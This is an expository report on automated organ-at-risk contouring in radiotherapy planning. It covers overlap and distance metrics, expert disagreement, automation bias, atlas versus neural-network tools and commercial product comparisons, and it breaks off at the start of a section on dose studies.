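# How clinicians rely on automated organ segmentation in radiotherapy planning, and how that reliance should be calibrated

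## Organ contours in radiotherapy planning, and what it means to rely on software for them

External-beam radiotherapy treats cancer by aiming ionising radiation at a tumour, usually in daily sessions over several weeks. The beams also cross healthy tissue, and the dose a healthy organ absorbs directly influences the patient's side effects. Before treatment, hospital staff therefore outline the tumour region and the organs around it on a scan. Each outline is called a contour, and a healthy organ whose dose the plan must limit is called an organ at risk.

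Staff used to draw every contour by hand. Nikolov, Blackwell and colleagues (2018) reported in *Deep learning to achieve clinically applicable segmentation of head and neck anatomy* that this took four hours or more for some head and neck cases. Their neural network outlined 21 organs in under 30 seconds per scan, on average. In many clinics, software now produces the first version of most organ contours, and a clinician reviews, edits and approves it. How far the clinician should rely on the software, and for which organs, matters because missed errors reach the patient and needless checking uses up the time the software saved.

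### One patient, from scan to treatment

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Iranian hospital plans treatment for early prostate cancer. The patient lies on his back with a full bladder while a CT scanner records cross-sections 3 to 5 mm apart. Somebody then has to outline the prostate, bladder, rectum and heads of the two thigh bones on those cross-sections.

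Who draws the contours varies. In the Iranian study, oncologists drew them all. In Britain, many departments leave the organs at risk to trained planning staff, either therapeutic radiographers (called radiation technologists in other countries) or dosimetrists, who specialise in treatment plans. The oncologist keeps overall responsibility for the treatment. Where the clinic has contouring software, it drafts the contours before the planning staff open the scan. The staff correct the draft, and the oncologist reviews and approves the set. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) makes whoever approves a contour, usually the oncologist, responsible for its clinical use.

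Medical physicists commission the software, meaning they test it before the clinic adopts it, and they also check finished plans. Roper, Lin and Rong (2022), in *Extensive upfront validation and testing are needed prior to the clinical implementation*, point out that in most clinics the people who introduce a contouring tool are often not the people who use it every day. The first group therefore has to tell the second where the tool fails before that knowledge can help anyone reviewing contours.

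The planning system uses the final contours to calculate how much radiation each organ would receive. The patient's prescription is 70 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) in 35 sessions, and each organ at risk has dose limits. In the Iranian clinic, less than half of the rectum may receive 50 Gy or more, and less than a quarter may receive 65 Gy or more; the mean dose to each femoral head must stay below 37 Gy. A planner positions the beams, and the system computes the dose in every voxel, the scan's unit of volume. For each organ, it then plots a dose-volume histogram, a curve showing the share of the organ that receives at least a given dose. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* (Baroudi, Brock and colleagues, 2023) describes this as reducing a three-dimensional dose distribution to a one-dimensional graph. The planner checks the graph against the limits and, if the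 plan fails one, changes the beams and tries again.

The volume inside the contour is the denominator in this calculation. Suppose the rectum contour encloses 60 cm³, of which 18 cm³ receives 65 Gy or more. That is 30%, which exceeds the limit, so the planner has to reduce the dose. If the software instead extends the contour too far up the bowel and includes another 20 cm³ of lightly irradiated tissue, the fraction becomes 18 out of 80, or 22.5%, and the plan passes, even though the patient and the beams are the same.

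The prostate in this example is the target volume, the region meant to receive the prescribed dose. A target volume generally includes the tumour and any tissue where the oncologist suspects microscopic spread. Planners then add a margin for movement and imprecise positioning. In the Iranian study, this margin was typically 5 to 10 mm, and 5 to 6 mm at the back, where the rectum lies. Drawing a target often relies on information that is not on the planning scan and comes from a physical examination, endoscopy or other images. When the Royal College of Radiologists published its guidance in November 2024, no commercial system outlined the visible tumour, though several drew regions such as the prostate or the lymph nodes.

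Clinicians already use software routinely to contour organs at risk. *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, found that about two thirds used AI-based contouring in daily practice, and more than 90% of those users applied it to organs at risk. Reviewers can also check contours of these organs against published definitions. Organs at risk are therefore the natural place to study how people rely on contouring software, and targets matter mainly as the harder case.

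### Measuring the distance between two contours

Most studies of contouring software compare two contours of the same organ, often the software's and an expert's, and reduce the difference to a number. In the notation used here, A and B are the two regions, |A| is the volume of A, ∂A is its surface, and d(a, ∂B) is the shortest distance from a point a on ∂A to ∂B.

The most common measure is the Dice score, which appears in 21 of the 25 studies that Darby, Kilgour and colleagues reviewed in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (2026).

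Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

It runs from 0, for no shared volume, to 1, for perfect overlap. Surface Dice, which Nikolov and colleagues introduced, leaves the interior out and counts only the parts of each surface that lie within a tolerance τ of the other:

Surface Dice(τ) = (area of ∂A within τ of ∂B + area of ∂B within τ of ∂A) / (area of ∂A + area of ∂B)

They reasoned that a reviewer's workload depends on how much of the outline needs redrawing, so a surface Dice of 0.95 should mean that about 5% of the surface needs correction. They set the tolerance τ separately for each organ, at the 95th percentile of the distances between experts' contours.

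The remaining two measures are distances in millimetres, and smaller values mean closer agreement. The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) is

HD95 = max { P95 of d(a, ∂B) over ∂A ; P95 of d(b, ∂A) over ∂B }

where P95 is the distance within which 95% of a surface lies. The plain Hausdorff distance takes the single worst point, which one stray voxel can determine, and HD95 drops the worst twentieth of each surface to avoid that. The mean distance to agreement averages instead:

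Mean distance = ½ { mean of d(a, ∂B) over ∂A + mean of d(b, ∂A) over ∂B }

Programs that calculate these metrics can give different results for the same pair of contours. *MeshMetrics* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2025) compared 11 open-source tools and reports that, at the extremes, their results could differ by more than 100 mm in percentile Hausdorff distance and by more than 30 percentage points in surface Dice. Some tools used different definitions (the mean distance has a second version, which pools the two surfaces before averaging), and others extracted the surface from the voxels in different ways. A small difference in HD95 between two papers therefore means little unless both used the same program.

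The Dice score has a more basic weakness, which a sphere makes plain. Take a spherical organ of radius r and let the software draw it 1 mm too small all round. The smaller sphere lies wholly inside the larger one, so the shared volume is just the smaller volume, and the factor 4π/3 cancels:

Dice = 2(r − 1)³ / (r³ + (r − 1)³)

At r = 30 mm this gives 2 × 24,389 / 51,389, or about 0.95. At r = 4 mm it gives 2 × 27 / 91, or about 0.59. The error is the same for both spheres, with an HD95 and mean distance of 1 mm and a surface Dice of 1 at any tolerance of 1 mm or more.

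Real organs vary in size far more than these two spheres. In the scans that Nikolov and colleagues used, volumes ran from about 65 mm³ for the cochlea, in the inner ear, to about 1,400,000 mm³ for the brain. A sphere with the brain's volume would score 0.98 after losing a millimetre all round, and one with the cochlea's volume about 0.36. A clinic that required a Dice score of 0.80 for every structure would reject the 4 mm sphere for a 1 mm error but accept the 30 mm sphere with its boundary nearly 4 mm out of place everywhere. No single threshold works for all organs, and *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists small structures among the known hazards of the score.

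Surface Dice avoids the size problem, but it can change abruptly with the tolerance. For the shrunken sphere, it falls from 1 to 0 as the tolerance drops below 1 mm. Tolerances in medical imaging are mostly between 1 and 3 mm, about the size of a voxel, so programs that measure distance from voxel to voxel produce scores that jump in steps. Surface Dice may still be the best single guide to what clinicians accept. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study of 49 female pelvis cases in which, of 13 measures compared, surface Dice with a 1 to 3 mm tolerance best matched clinical acceptability.

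All of these measures can miss a gross error confined to one spot on a large organ, because it adds little to a mean, reduces overlap only slightly, and may fall within the largest 5% of distances, which HD95 discards. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that per-organ geometric measures are unlikely to catch such failures and names visual inspection as the main way to find them. The measures also don't account for where the dose goes, so a 3 mm error on the side of the rectum that faces the prostate counts the same as one on the far side.

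### Why no contour is simply the truth

All four measures need a reference contour to compare against, but experts draw that contour differently. Inter-observer variability is the difference between contours that several clinicians draw of the same organ on the same scan. Arjmandi and colleagues measured it by having two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outline the same 15 patients by hand twice, at least two weeks apart. The oncologists believed they were outlining 30 different patients. They agreed well on the bladder, with a Dice score of 0.91 and an HD95 of 3.9 mm, but less well on the rectum, with a Dice score of 0.76 and an HD95 of 20.1 mm. The 2 cm gap probably came from disagreement over where the rectum begins and ends, rather than from unsteady tracing of its wall. Each oncologist's second rectum contours also differed from their first, with Dice scores of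 0.84 for one and 0.88 for the other.

Across the studies that Darby and colleagues reviewed, agreement was high for organs with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and heart, and much poorer for the cochlea and the muscles of the throat. Organ size complicates the comparison, because the same error in millimetres lowers the Dice score more for a small organ. In one of the studies, from 2015, eight oncologists who contoured the cochlea by hand reached Dice scores of only about 0.37. A uniform error of 1 mm on a sphere of the same volume gives 0.36, so the oncologists may have disagreed by little more than a millimetre.

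Some disagreement comes from how the organ is defined and would remain even with perfect eyesight and a perfect scan. Nikolov and colleagues found that the published guideline they followed defines the top of the brainstem imprecisely, and their network often made errors there. Their protocol counted a vein that runs through the parotid, a salivary gland, as part of the gland only where glandular tissue fully surrounds it, and annotators could differ on that too. The right contour also depends on the dose limit it will be used with. In an example from the Royal College of Radiologists, one cervical cancer trial limited dose to the whole abdominal cavity and another limited dose to the loops of bowel. A contour drawn for one trial would be wrong for the other, because researchers derived each limit from its own definition of the organ.

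Researchers deal with disagreement between experts by building a reference contour. Several experts may agree on one, or a statistical algorithm may combine their separate drawings into a probable outline. Nikolov and colleagues had one radiographer draw each organ, a second review the drawing and a specialist oncologist arbitrate. They did this partly because experienced radiographers and oncologists judged that the contours supplied with one of their public data sets either broke the chosen protocol or fell short of clinical quality. Such a reference is still only the best available stand-in for the true outline, and the Royal College calls manual contours "only ever a surrogate for ground truth". It is therefore hard to call an automated contour wrong if it differs from the reference by no more than experts differ among themselves.

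High agreement can also mislead, because two people who start from the same draft will end up with similar contours whether or not the draft was right. When the two Iranian oncologists edited the same software drafts instead of drawing from scratch, their agreement on the rectum rose from 0.76 to 0.90. But their edited contours of the rectum and prostate were generally no closer to a consensus reference than the ones they had drawn by hand.

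### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a person's belief that the software will do its job, whereas reliance is how closely they check a contour and whether they then accept, edit or redraw it. The two don't always match. At the end of a long clinic, an oncologist who distrusts the software may still approve its contours without checking them, and one who trusts it may go through every slice because the department requires it. In *Contouring in transition*, 92% of users called the software helpful, which is evidence of their attitude but doesn't show how many of them scrolled through the whole organ before approving its contour.

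Over-reliance means accepting an automated contour that should have been corrected. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the typical example of a tumour in the middle of the chest that pushes the oesophagus aside, which can lead software to contour the organ wrongly. If the reviewer accepts a contour drawn where the oesophagus would normally lie, the plan protects the wrong tissue. Under-reliance means redrawing or editing a contour that was already good enough. The College also describes a tendency to touch up automated contours until they look more like a person's work, with minimal effect on the plan. For example, a radiographer might waste ten minutes smoothing the outline of a bladder that is already well within its dose limits.

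Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. For example, an oncologist may have read in the notes that surgeons removed the patient's left submandibular gland, yet the software has drawn one in the scar tissue, with a smooth and plausible outline. She notices, assumes that the software has detected something she cannot see, and leaves it. Haste or a weak grasp of anatomy could have led to the same approval, and the record would look identical. The Royal College separates automation bias from anchoring bias, in which the first version a person sees pulls their judgement towards it even when they have no contrary evidence to ignore. A reviewer shows anchoring when they move a misplaced border only halfway to where they would have drawn it unaided.

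These causes are hard for an outside observer to tell apart. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues found that the accuracy of physician-supervised contours in bladder cancer depended strongly on the accuracy of the software's draft. They attribute the loss of precision to automation bias, which is a reasonable explanation, but a scan that is hard for the software may also be hard for the physician. The same pattern would then appear with less bias than it suggests.

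Psychologists who study automation divide the mistakes people make when relying on it into errors of omission and errors of commission. In contouring, an error of omission occurs when the software leaves out tissue that belongs to the organ and the reviewer does not add it. For an organ at risk, this tends to leave part of the organ unprotected. The software can also miss an organ entirely. Nikolov and colleagues found that their network did not draw the lens of the eye in several test scans, which would leave a reviewer no outline to check. An error of commission occurs when the software includes tissue that does not belong to the organ, such as a piece of windpipe in the oesophagus, and the reviewer does not remove it. This can lead the planner to reduce the dose to the tumour to spare tissue that did not need sparing.

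Calibrated reliance means checking each contour as closely as its chance of error and the harm of that error warrant. For the prostate patient, a well-calibrated oncologist would check the front wall of the rectum slice by slice, since it lies next to the target and the dose there is high. She would also check the rectum's upper and lower ends, where even experienced colleagues disagree. A brief look at the femoral heads would be enough, because their edges are sharp and their dose limit applies to the mean, which a small border error barely changes. If the patient had a metal hip, she would need to look more closely, because implants distort the scan and software may not recognise them. Calibration describes how an oncologist divides her attention across many contours, so she can be well calibrated and still miss an occasional error, while an oncologist who never misses any may be spending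 hours on checks that change no plan.

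## Accuracy comparisons of atlas, library and learned tools

An oncologist needs to know which organs her clinic's software tends to get wrong, and in which patients, so that she can check those contours more carefully. How the software works gives her a first idea. An atlas tool carries over contours from one earlier patient, a library tool combines contours from several, and a learned tool labels the scan with a neural network trained on contoured scans, often several hundred. Researchers have compared these tools mostly by their average scores on fairly ordinary patients. These comparisons are a reasonable guide to which organs are difficult, but a poor guide to how often a tool makes a rare, large error.

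### Tools that copy contours from earlier patients

An atlas is a scan on which an expert has already contoured the organs. The software shifts and rotates the atlas scan until the two bodies roughly line up. It then bends the atlas scan locally until it resembles the new one, a step known as deformable registration. In a typical version, it searches for a displacement u(x) at each point x that minimises

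Σ [N(x) − A(x + u(x))]² + λ R(u)

Here N and A are the brightness of the new scan and the atlas scan, R(u) grows as the displacement becomes less smooth, and λ sets how heavily smoothness counts. The software then uses the same displacement to move the atlas contours onto the new patient.

Atlas software matches the brightness of the two scans rather than their organs, and the atlas contours move with the image. Where two neighbouring organs look equally grey, many displacements match equally well, and the smoothness term, which penalises abrupt displacements, largely determines where the border falls. If the patient's bladder is full and the atlas patient's was nearly empty, a correct match needs a large, abrupt displacement, so the contour tends to stop short of the bladder's true edge. Metal implants cast bright and dark streaks across a CT scan, and the software may bend the atlas to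 fit them. A scan that ends halfway down the chest can disrupt the initial alignment.

Registration can stretch or squeeze tissue in the atlas but cannot remove it, so if surgeons have taken out a patient's salivary gland, an atlas tool will normally still draw one, squeezed into whatever lies in its place.

*Deep learning for autosegmentation for radiotherapy treatment planning* (Erdur, Rusche and colleagues, 2024) notes that the accuracy of an atlas tool depends largely on how closely the patient resembles the atlas. Developers therefore moved to libraries, typically of 10 to 30 contoured scans. A library tool selects the scans most similar to the new one and registers each to it separately, producing several candidate contours for every organ. The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote, in which a voxel belongs to the organ if more than half of the candidates include it.

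Voting cancels registration errors that point in different directions, provided that the organ is large compared with the errors. If three candidates for an oesophagus 15 mm wide are each 10 mm off centre, spaced evenly around the true position, their centres lie about 17 mm apart. No two candidates overlap, so the vote produces no oesophagus. The same errors would barely change the result for a bladder 80 mm wide. Voting also cannot correct an error that all the candidates share. If every patient in the library had both submandibular glands, every candidate will include both, even for a patient who has only one.

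STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation) is a more elaborate way to combine contours, and researchers also use it to build reference contours. It gives more weight to contours that appear more reliable. For each contour, it estimates a sensitivity p, the chance that the contour includes a voxel that belongs to the organ, and a specificity q, the chance that it leaves out a voxel that does not. Because the organ's true boundary is unknown, the algorithm uses the current values of p and q to estimate how likely each voxel is to belong to the organ, then uses those probabilities to update p and q, and repeats both steps until the values stabilize.

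Suppose candidate A includes a certain voxel, while B and C leave it out. A majority vote excludes the voxel. Now suppose that STAPLE has estimated p and q at 0.95 for A and at 0.70 for B and C, and that the voxel was equally likely to be inside or outside to begin with. The odds that it belongs to the organ are

(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.30 / 0.70) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 3.5

which is a probability of about 0.78, so STAPLE includes it. The weakness of the method is that p and q measure agreement with the other contours, because there is nothing else to measure against. If four of five candidates land on the same wrong structure, STAPLE will give the fifth little weight.

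### Tools that label each voxel

A learned tool contours organs with a trained neural network instead of copying contours from a stored patient. Its developers trained the network by repeatedly running contoured scans through it, comparing its labels with the experts', and adjusting its weights to reduce the difference. Erdur and colleagues call the U-Net by far the most widely applied design. *Evaluation of AI‐based auto‐contouring tools in radiotherapy*, a single-hospital study of two unnamed commercial tools, reports that both use a U-Net and that their makers trained them on public scans but did not fully disclose the designs.

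The U-Net has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, layers of small filters respond to edges and textures. The image shrinks between layers, so deeper layers cover more of the body and can pick up context, such as a position between the lungs, but the shrinking blurs the exact location of each edge. The decoder enlarges the image to full size, and skip connections restore the edges by copying the encoder's earlier, sharper maps to the matching decoder layers. The network then gives every voxel a score for each organ and for background. The software assigns each voxel the label with the highest score, and the border of each labelled region is the contour.

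The basic design of a learned tool does not require an organ to be a single piece, to continue from one slice to the next, or to appear at all. Learned tools can therefore produce gaps, stray fragments and empty contours, which are unlikely with software that deforms a complete outline to fit the scan. A learned tool can also, in principle, leave out an organ that surgeons have removed, though the surrounding anatomy may still lead it to label scar tissue as a gland.

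The other main weakness of learned tools is handling scans unlike their training data. Erdur and colleagues use the term domain shift for differences between hospitals in scanners, scanning protocols and medical practice. If developers left out patients with metal hips, the tool has not been trained on the streaks that metal causes. A truncated scan lacks some of the context that the deeper layers use. Learned tools also reproduce the drawing habits of whoever contoured the training scans, including any that the buyer's clinic does not share.

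Developers moved from atlases to networks within a few years. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine ran public contouring contests in 2017, on CT scans of the chest, and in 2019, on MRI scans of the head and neck. Contestants did not have to enter commercial products, so the results are of limited use to a clinic choosing one today. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) covers the move from atlases to networks and then to promptable models, which aim to take account of what the user wants outlined. The comparisons below concern the earlier, task-specific networks.

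### A library tool and a learned tool on the same 90 scans

In *Clinical evaluation of deep learning and atlas‐based auto‐segmentation*, Gibbons, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested two products from one company, Mirada, on scans from an Australian cancer centre, 30 each of the head and neck, chest and male pelvis. They call the older product an atlas tool, but it is a library tool in this report's terms because it combined 15 local scans per region by majority vote. Mirada had trained the learned tool on 437 to 698 scans per region from two Dutch hospitals. As the reference, they used the contours that one specialist oncologist per region had drawn for treatment.

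The table gives the median Dice score and the median plain Hausdorff distance (the largest gap between two contours). "No clear difference" means the difference between the tools was not statistically significant.

| Organ | Dice, library tool | Dice, learned tool | Hausdorff, library tool | Hausdorff, learned tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parotid glands | 0.80 | 0.87 | 18.5 mm | 10.7 mm |
| Submandibular glands | 0.68 | 0.80 | 8.8 mm | 6.9 mm |
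| Brainstem | 0.83 | 0.85 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Spinal cord | 0.82 | 0.86 | 5.2 mm | 2.9 mm |
| Mandible (lower jaw) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 15.8 mm | 12.2 mm |
| Lungs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 22.4 mm | 18.2 mm |
| Heart | 0.96 | 0.96 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Oesophagus | 0.48 | 0.74 | 18.8 mm | 12.4 mm |
| Rectum | 0.77 | 0.87 | 12.3 mm | 9.6 mm |
| Bladder | 0.88 | 0.96 | 19.3 mm | 12.8 mm |
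| Femoral heads | 0.96 | 0.98 | 9.0 mm (left) | 6.8 mm (left) |

The learned tool gained most on soft organs that vary in shape or position between patients, which are the hardest to register. The two tools had the same Dice scores on the lungs, which contrast sharply with their surroundings. The oesophagus had the lowest Dice score with either tool. It is thin and its edges show poorly on CT, which makes it hard to segment by registration, voting or a network.

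The tools differed in data as well as method, because the learned tool drew on roughly 30 to 45 times as many patients. Gibbons and colleagues cite earlier work in which library tools stopped improving as the library grew, so a bigger library might not have closed the gap. The library tool's one advantage was that staff had curated its scans to fit the department's own rules. This probably explains the one clear result in its favour, a Hausdorff distance for the oral cavity of 11.6 mm, against 12.8 mm for the learned tool. Gibbons and colleagues attribute this difference to how each tool handled pockets of air.

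Five radiation therapists, each assigned a different set of organs, also graded the contours without knowing which tool had made them. They accepted a contour if no more than 10% of its slices needed correction. In the pelvis, they accepted 28.3% of the library tool's contours and 81.7% of the learned tool's. They accepted none of the library tool's bladder contours and about 87% of the learned tool's. But they rejected 27% of the learned tool's heart contours, despite their median Dice score of 0.96, and 87% of its oesophagus contours, which were often missing from some slices.

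Better accuracy did not always save time. When all five therapists edited the contours, the bladder took 0.7 minutes with the learned tool, compared with 3.0 with the library tool and 2.8 by hand. The oesophagus took 4.0 minutes with either tool, even though the learned tool's Dice score was far higher, and only 3.6 minutes by hand. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that a poor contour may need editing on every slice, whereas someone drawing by hand can outline every second or third slice and let the planning system fill in the rest.

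### Commercial learned tools compared with one another

Most current comparisons are between learned tools. Doolan, Charalambous and colleagues (2023), in *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring*, tested products from Mirada, MVision, Radformation, RaySearch and TheraPanacea on 80 patients at a cancer centre in Cyprus. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software*, tested Limbus, MIM, Radformation and Siemens on abdominal scans from 111 patients. Miovecz, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of three deep learning contouring models for head and neck*, tested Mirada, Limbus and MVision on 20 Hungarian patients with cancer of the larynx or lower throat.

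The next table shows the range of Dice scores from the lowest-scoring tool to the highest. The first two columns use medians and the last uses means.

| Organ | Doolan and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Miovecz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 0.95 or more | – | – |
| Liver | 0.96 or more | 0.92–0.95 | – |
| Kidneys | – | 0.89–0.94 | – |
| Stomach | – | 0.83–0.87 | – |
| Brainstem | – | – | 0.87–0.91 |
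| Parotid glands | 0.81–0.88 | – | 0.87–0.94 |
| Submandibular glands | 0.75–0.90 | – | 0.80–0.92 |
| Spinal cord or canal | 0.69–0.83 | – | 0.57–0.86 |
| Oesophagus | – | – | 0.40–0.86 |
| Bowel | 0.59–0.76 | – | – |
| Optic nerves and their crossing | 0.53–0.68 | – | – |
| Lacrimal (tear) glands | 0.52–0.61 | – | – |

Differences between organs are mostly larger than differences between products. Lungs and liver scored well with every tool that segmented them, while bowel and optic nerves scored poorly with every tool. The optic nerves and lacrimal glands scored low partly because they are small. Patient selection may also have affected the liver scores. Doolan and colleagues scored the liver in patients with breast or lung cancer, whereas some of Fan and colleagues' patients had drains or stents in their bile ducts. The studies also used different references and software releases, so patient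 selection is only a likely explanation.

The two widest ranges in the table, for the oesophagus and the spinal canal, come from a difference in definition. Mirada's tool drew the spinal cord, while the Hungarian reference was the canal around it. It also drew a shorter length of oesophagus. On average, 95% of its spinal contour lay inside the reference but covered only 42% of it. The Dice score is the harmonic mean of those two shares:

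Dice = 2 × 0.95 × 0.42 / (0.95 + 0.42) ≈ 0.58

This is close to the mean of 0.57 that Miovecz and colleagues measured. Mirada's tool had the lowest mean over all seven organs, at 0.80 against 0.85 for both others. Without these two organs it had the highest, at 0.92 against 0.84 and 0.85. A clinic choosing by the overall average would have rejected the tool largely because it drew a different structure.

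Doolan and colleagues found similar mismatches. MVision's tool left the brainstem out of the brain, Radformation's often included parts of the teeth in the jaw, and the five companies defined the larynx so differently that the researchers excluded it. Such a mismatch affects nearly every patient in the same way. Staff who know about it can correct it routinely or ask the company for another definition, so it is much less dangerous than an error that appears without warning in one patient in fifty.

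Fan and colleagues looked for the second sort of error by picking out contours whose scores fell far outside each tool's usual range. A resident physicist, a physicist and an oncologist then reviewed these outliers for likely causes. Barium, a contrast liquid that patients swallow, was present in 10 of the 12 stomach outliers from Limbus and 21 of the 25 from Radformation. In all 31 cases, the tool had missed part of the stomach. One patient's stomach lay entirely on the right side of the body, level with the heart. Limbus missed part of it, and Radformation drew only a tiny volume lower down.

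The kidney results are more surprising, because contrast injected into a vein makes the kidneys easier for a person to see, yet all 25 of MIM's outliers on such scans were broken into fragments. Fan and colleagues suspect the training data lacked enough contrast scans, at least for the tools that failed on barium. Whatever the cause, a reviewer cannot assume the software will do well wherever she can see the anatomy clearly. Some errors had no obvious trigger. Radformation's liver contour ran into the heart or stomach in 12 of its 13 outliers, three of them without barium.

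### Time saved and blinded ratings

Estimates of time saved depend heavily on what the researchers timed. For prostate patients, Doolan and colleagues report savings of 82% to more than 99%, based on three patients per tool. The highest figure comes from a mean correction time of 0.1 minutes for ten structures. Six seconds is too short to inspect ten structures, so the researchers probably timed only the oncologist's editing. Gibbons and colleagues included review time and found a saving of 65% across three pelvic organs.

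A hospital team evaluated OSAIRIS, an open-source learned tool for the head and neck and the male pelvis, while developing it into a medical device. It saved clinicians 5.4 minutes (36%) per prostate patient and 30.3 minutes (67%) per head and neck patient. Based on those figures, contouring by hand would have taken about 15 minutes for prostate and 45 minutes for head and neck. The prostate saving is much smaller than the one found in Cyprus, but the two teams contoured different sets of organs.

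The OSAIRIS team also found that the Hausdorff distance predicted editing time better than the Dice score did, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Doolan and colleagues had argued the opposite, citing earlier work in which the Hausdorff distance did not track editing time because it ignores how much of the outline needs changing. Pooling organs might explain some of the disagreement. A large organ can have both a larger worst error and more slices to edit, which would produce a correlation across organs even if the distance predicted little for any single organ.

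In a blinded rating, clinicians judge contours without knowing who or what drew them, which avoids treating one expert's drawing as the truth. In the OSAIRIS evaluation, clinicians rated contours drawn by OSAIRIS, other commercial tools and their colleagues, including the colleagues' contours that served as the gold standard. They did not rate the gold-standard contours more highly than the automated ones.

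This is good evidence that the tools' typical contours were about as acceptable as a colleague's, but weaker evidence that they were equally safe. The result depends on how well the raters notice errors, and raters who skim will give a subtly wrong contour the same score as a good one.

Most studies leave out human contours. Inverarity, Caswell-Midwinter and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring*, collected ratings from the staff who routinely reviewed contours in English public hospitals. Of 396 automated sets, 15.9% needed no edits, 64.4% minor edits, 16.2% moderate edits and 3.5% major edits. No breast set needed more than minor edits, while prostate and head and neck sets needed the most. The figures are useful because they come from routine work at several hospitals. But reviewers did not grade manual contours on the same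 scale, so it is unknown whether more than 15.9% of colleagues' sets would have needed no edits. Each grade also covered a whole set, so one poor contour could have lowered the grade for several good ones.

Comparing ratings between studies is harder still. In a conference abstract in the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026), Mackay and colleagues reviewed 132 papers with clinicians' ratings of automated contours and counted 126 different scales. Researchers did not mention blinding in 73 of the papers, used a single rater in 29, and included a formal statistical test of rater agreement in only 15. Because the scales differ, a contour that needs correction on a quarter of its slices is a reject on the Australian scale described above, but would typically need only "minor corrections" on the Hungarian one.

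The Hungarian ratings also depended on the rater. A dosimetrist and an oncologist graded the same contours blind on a scale from 1 to 3, and the dosimetrist was stricter with all three tools. Both ranked Mirada's tool last, and across the two raters it was worst on six of the seven organs. Miovecz and colleagues attribute this to its different definitions of the oesophagus and spinal canal. Those differences cannot fully explain the ranking, because Mirada's tool also came last on four organs where all three companies use the same definition and where its geometric scores were the highest.

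### Errors that averages hide

The reference contours may explain the mismatch. Miovecz and colleagues had the oncologist draw them without seeing the automated contours, but on re-analysis they found that 49 of 476 comparisons (10.3%) used a reference effectively identical to a tool's own contour. Of those 49, 28 matched Mirada's. They could not establish how this had happened. An identical reference gives a near-perfect score whatever the quality of the contour, so these matches would have raised Mirada's accuracy scores without improving its ratings. When the researchers removed the affected references, the analysis only partly confirmed Mirada's lead.

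Most biases in the reference are subtler. *Evaluating deep learning auto-contouring for lung radiation therapy*, a review, found that the studies with the highest Dice scores for most organs had used ordinary manual contours as the reference. It suggests that networks score better against such contours because developers mostly train them on the same kind. That is plausible, though those studies may also have had patients whose organs were easier to contour. The reference can also bias scores downward. In Fan and colleagues' study, 19 of Radformation's 25 kidney outliers and 18 of Siemens's 23 involved clinical contours that treated the renal pelvis, where urine collects, inconsistently. Both tools had followed the published guideline more closely than the clinicians had.

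Patient selection is a bigger problem for anyone interested in failures. Gibbons and colleagues left out patients with hip implants, with a gel spacer between prostate and rectum, or with large tumours invading the salivary glands. Miovecz and colleagues excluded patients whose earlier neck surgery had changed the anatomy. Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues (2026), who describe a new tool for cervical cancer in *BAT-RM*, excluded scans that were truncated, had severe metal artefacts or had incomplete sets of contours. Each choice is defensible if the aim is to measure typical performance, but together they remove many of the patients on whom the software is most likely to fail.

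*CADS* (2025), which describes a whole-body contouring model, reports a further test on hospital cancer patients because good results on curated public scans may not carry over to diseased anatomy. The paper says this test does not formally demonstrate clinical usefulness, which would require several readers to make a blinded comparison of the model's contours with manual ones.

Small samples make rare failures hard to find even without exclusions. If a tool fails grossly in a share p of patients, the chance that n test patients include no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves reasonably open:

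p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Evaluation of multiple-vendor AI autocontouring solutions* (Goddard, Velten and colleagues, 2024) used ten patients per organ. If a tool has no failures in ten patients, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 20 patients, that limit falls to about 14%, and with 111 it is just under 3%. A clinic would need 299 patients of the relevant kind to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects 1% of them.

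The usual statistics can hide a gross failure. Radformation's liver contours had a median HD95 of 11.3 mm, but the worst was 117.8 mm. In the Hungarian study, MVision's tool returned an empty contour for one patient's left submandibular gland. This counted as a Dice score of 0 and lowered the mean for that gland from about 0.84 to 0.80, which looks like slightly worse performance in every patient. Distance measures are undefined for an empty contour, so this patient was excluded from them, and the mean HD95 was 2.5 mm. Mirada's tool drew no oesophagus in another patient, and the analysis of that organ used the 19 patients who had a contour.

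The software has also changed since these tests. Doolan and colleagues ran theirs in April 2022, and Fan and colleagues collected their contours between June 2021 and July 2022. Miovecz and colleagues published in September 2026 but tested Limbus version 1.5, which is older than the version 1.6 in Fan and colleagues' study. Inverarity and colleagues report that Mirada has since left the market. Newer releases may have fixed the problem with barium, and they may have other problems that nobody has published. A clinic can use these papers to choose which difficult scans to try, including ones with barium, stents, metal or a missing organ, but it has to test them on the release it intends to use.

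## Dose studies of which contour errors matter for treatment

A contour error affects the patient only if it changes the dose to an organ or to the tumour. Geometric scores do not measure this change, so in dose studies researchers calculate how much radiation the organs receive when the software's contours replace an expert's. Most automated errors change the dose very little. The exceptions tend to occur where an organ lies close to the target, and can occur even in contours that look nearly perfect.

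### Why the same error can be harmless or serious

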